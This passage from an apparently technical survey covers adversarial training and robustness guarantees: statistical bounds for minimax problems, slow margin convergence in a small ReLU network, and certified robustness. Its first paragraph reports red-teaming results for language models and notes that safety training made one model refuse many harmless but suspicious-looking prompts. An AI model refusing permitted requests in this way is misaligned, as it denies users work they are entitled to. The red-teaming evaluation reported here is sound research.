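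The gains on readable prompts cannot all be attributed to the non-zero-sum form, because Self-RedTeam also uses numerical scores and one set of weights for both roles, whereas AdvGame uses comparisons and two models. A version of AdvGame with numerical scores had a HarmBench attack rate of 14.9%, not far below Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, although its advantage on another test was larger. Safety training also lowered the compliance of the second model, Llama3.1-8B, with a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 98.8% to 69.9%.

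### What a statistical guarantee looks like

For classifiers, a generalisation bound would limit how much worse a solution can do on new data than on its training data. Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025), in *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex–Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, prove a related bound without assuming that the objective is convex. In their problem, random samples determine which values of x and y are allowed. They solve the minimax problem using only values that all M samples allow, and bound the probability that a new sample rules out the solution.

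The answer depends on the complexity k, the smallest number of samples that would give the same solution on their own. For a global minimax solution, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, the chance that a new sample rules it out is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{\beta}{M\binom{M}{k}}\right)^{1/(M-k)}$$

With M = 100 and β = 0.01, this is 13% for k = 1, 36% for k = 10 and 78% for k = 50. In a test problem with one variable on each side, the bound held in all 200 repetitions for each number of samples.

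Peng and colleagues also state a tighter bound for approximate stationary points, which are closer to what gradient methods find. The bound requires the sets of allowed values to be convex. They prove that a stationary point remains stationary when new samples do not exclude it. But the underlying theory also requires the algorithm to keep choosing that point, which takes a suitable selection rule when several points are stationary.

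Neither bound limits the classification error of an adversarially trained network. A new image does not change which weights or perturbations are allowed, so in this sense it can never rule out the solution. One could instead require the weights to classify each training image correctly under every allowed perturbation, so that a violation would be a robust error on a new image. But the network would then need zero robust errors in training, and k might be very large. The bound would be about 30% if a tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images determined the weights, and about 75% if half did.

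A held-out test set gives a much stronger result with less theory. For a fixed network and 10,000 fresh test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that accuracy on the whole distribution is at most 1.5 percentage points below accuracy on the test set. The same bound applies to accuracy under a fixed attack procedure. The bound fails if the same images were used to choose the checkpoint, which is why Rice and colleagues recommend a separate validation set.

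### How slowly a margin can grow

Guarantees about time can be discouraging even for tiny networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study ordinary gradient descent, without an attacker, on two training points: −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. The network has two ReLU units and computes

$$\max(0,\,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\,w_2x+b_2)$$

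The robustness margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearer training point. Its best value is 1, with the boundary at zero. Once each unit responds to only one of the points, the boundary lies at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

During training, the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln t after t steps. The boundary therefore approaches zero, but only at the rate 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate for almost every starting point at which the training loss is below 0.5.

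For example, take w₁ = 2.85 and w₂ = −0.25, with zero biases and a step size of 0.3. The boundary starts at zero, so the margin is perfect at first, but the unequal weights soon push the boundary away. According to the update equations, it is about 0.09 from zero after a million steps and still about 0.05 after a trillion. The classifier labels both points correctly throughout, and the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, so you can't tell from accuracy or loss how slowly the margin improves.

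Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to be faster, but they prove the rate only for this network. Adversarial training may avoid the problem, because it penalises a small margin directly. For instance, with a budget of 0.95, a boundary at 0.09 would leave one of the two points open to attack, with a high worst-case loss.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a network's label for a particular input. It does not depend on how training found the weights, so it requires neither convergence nor a saddle point. Exact methods translate the network into a logical or mixed-integer problem, but they do not always scale to large convolutional networks. Faster methods, which Rice and colleagues survey, use bounds that may be loose. Interval bound propagation, for example, passes a range of possible values through each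 layer. If one value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the correct class scores highest for all values in the final ranges, the label is safe. Because the method ignores how units vary together, it can fail to certify a safe label. The share of test images with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy for the test set, and the share that survives an attack is an upper bound.
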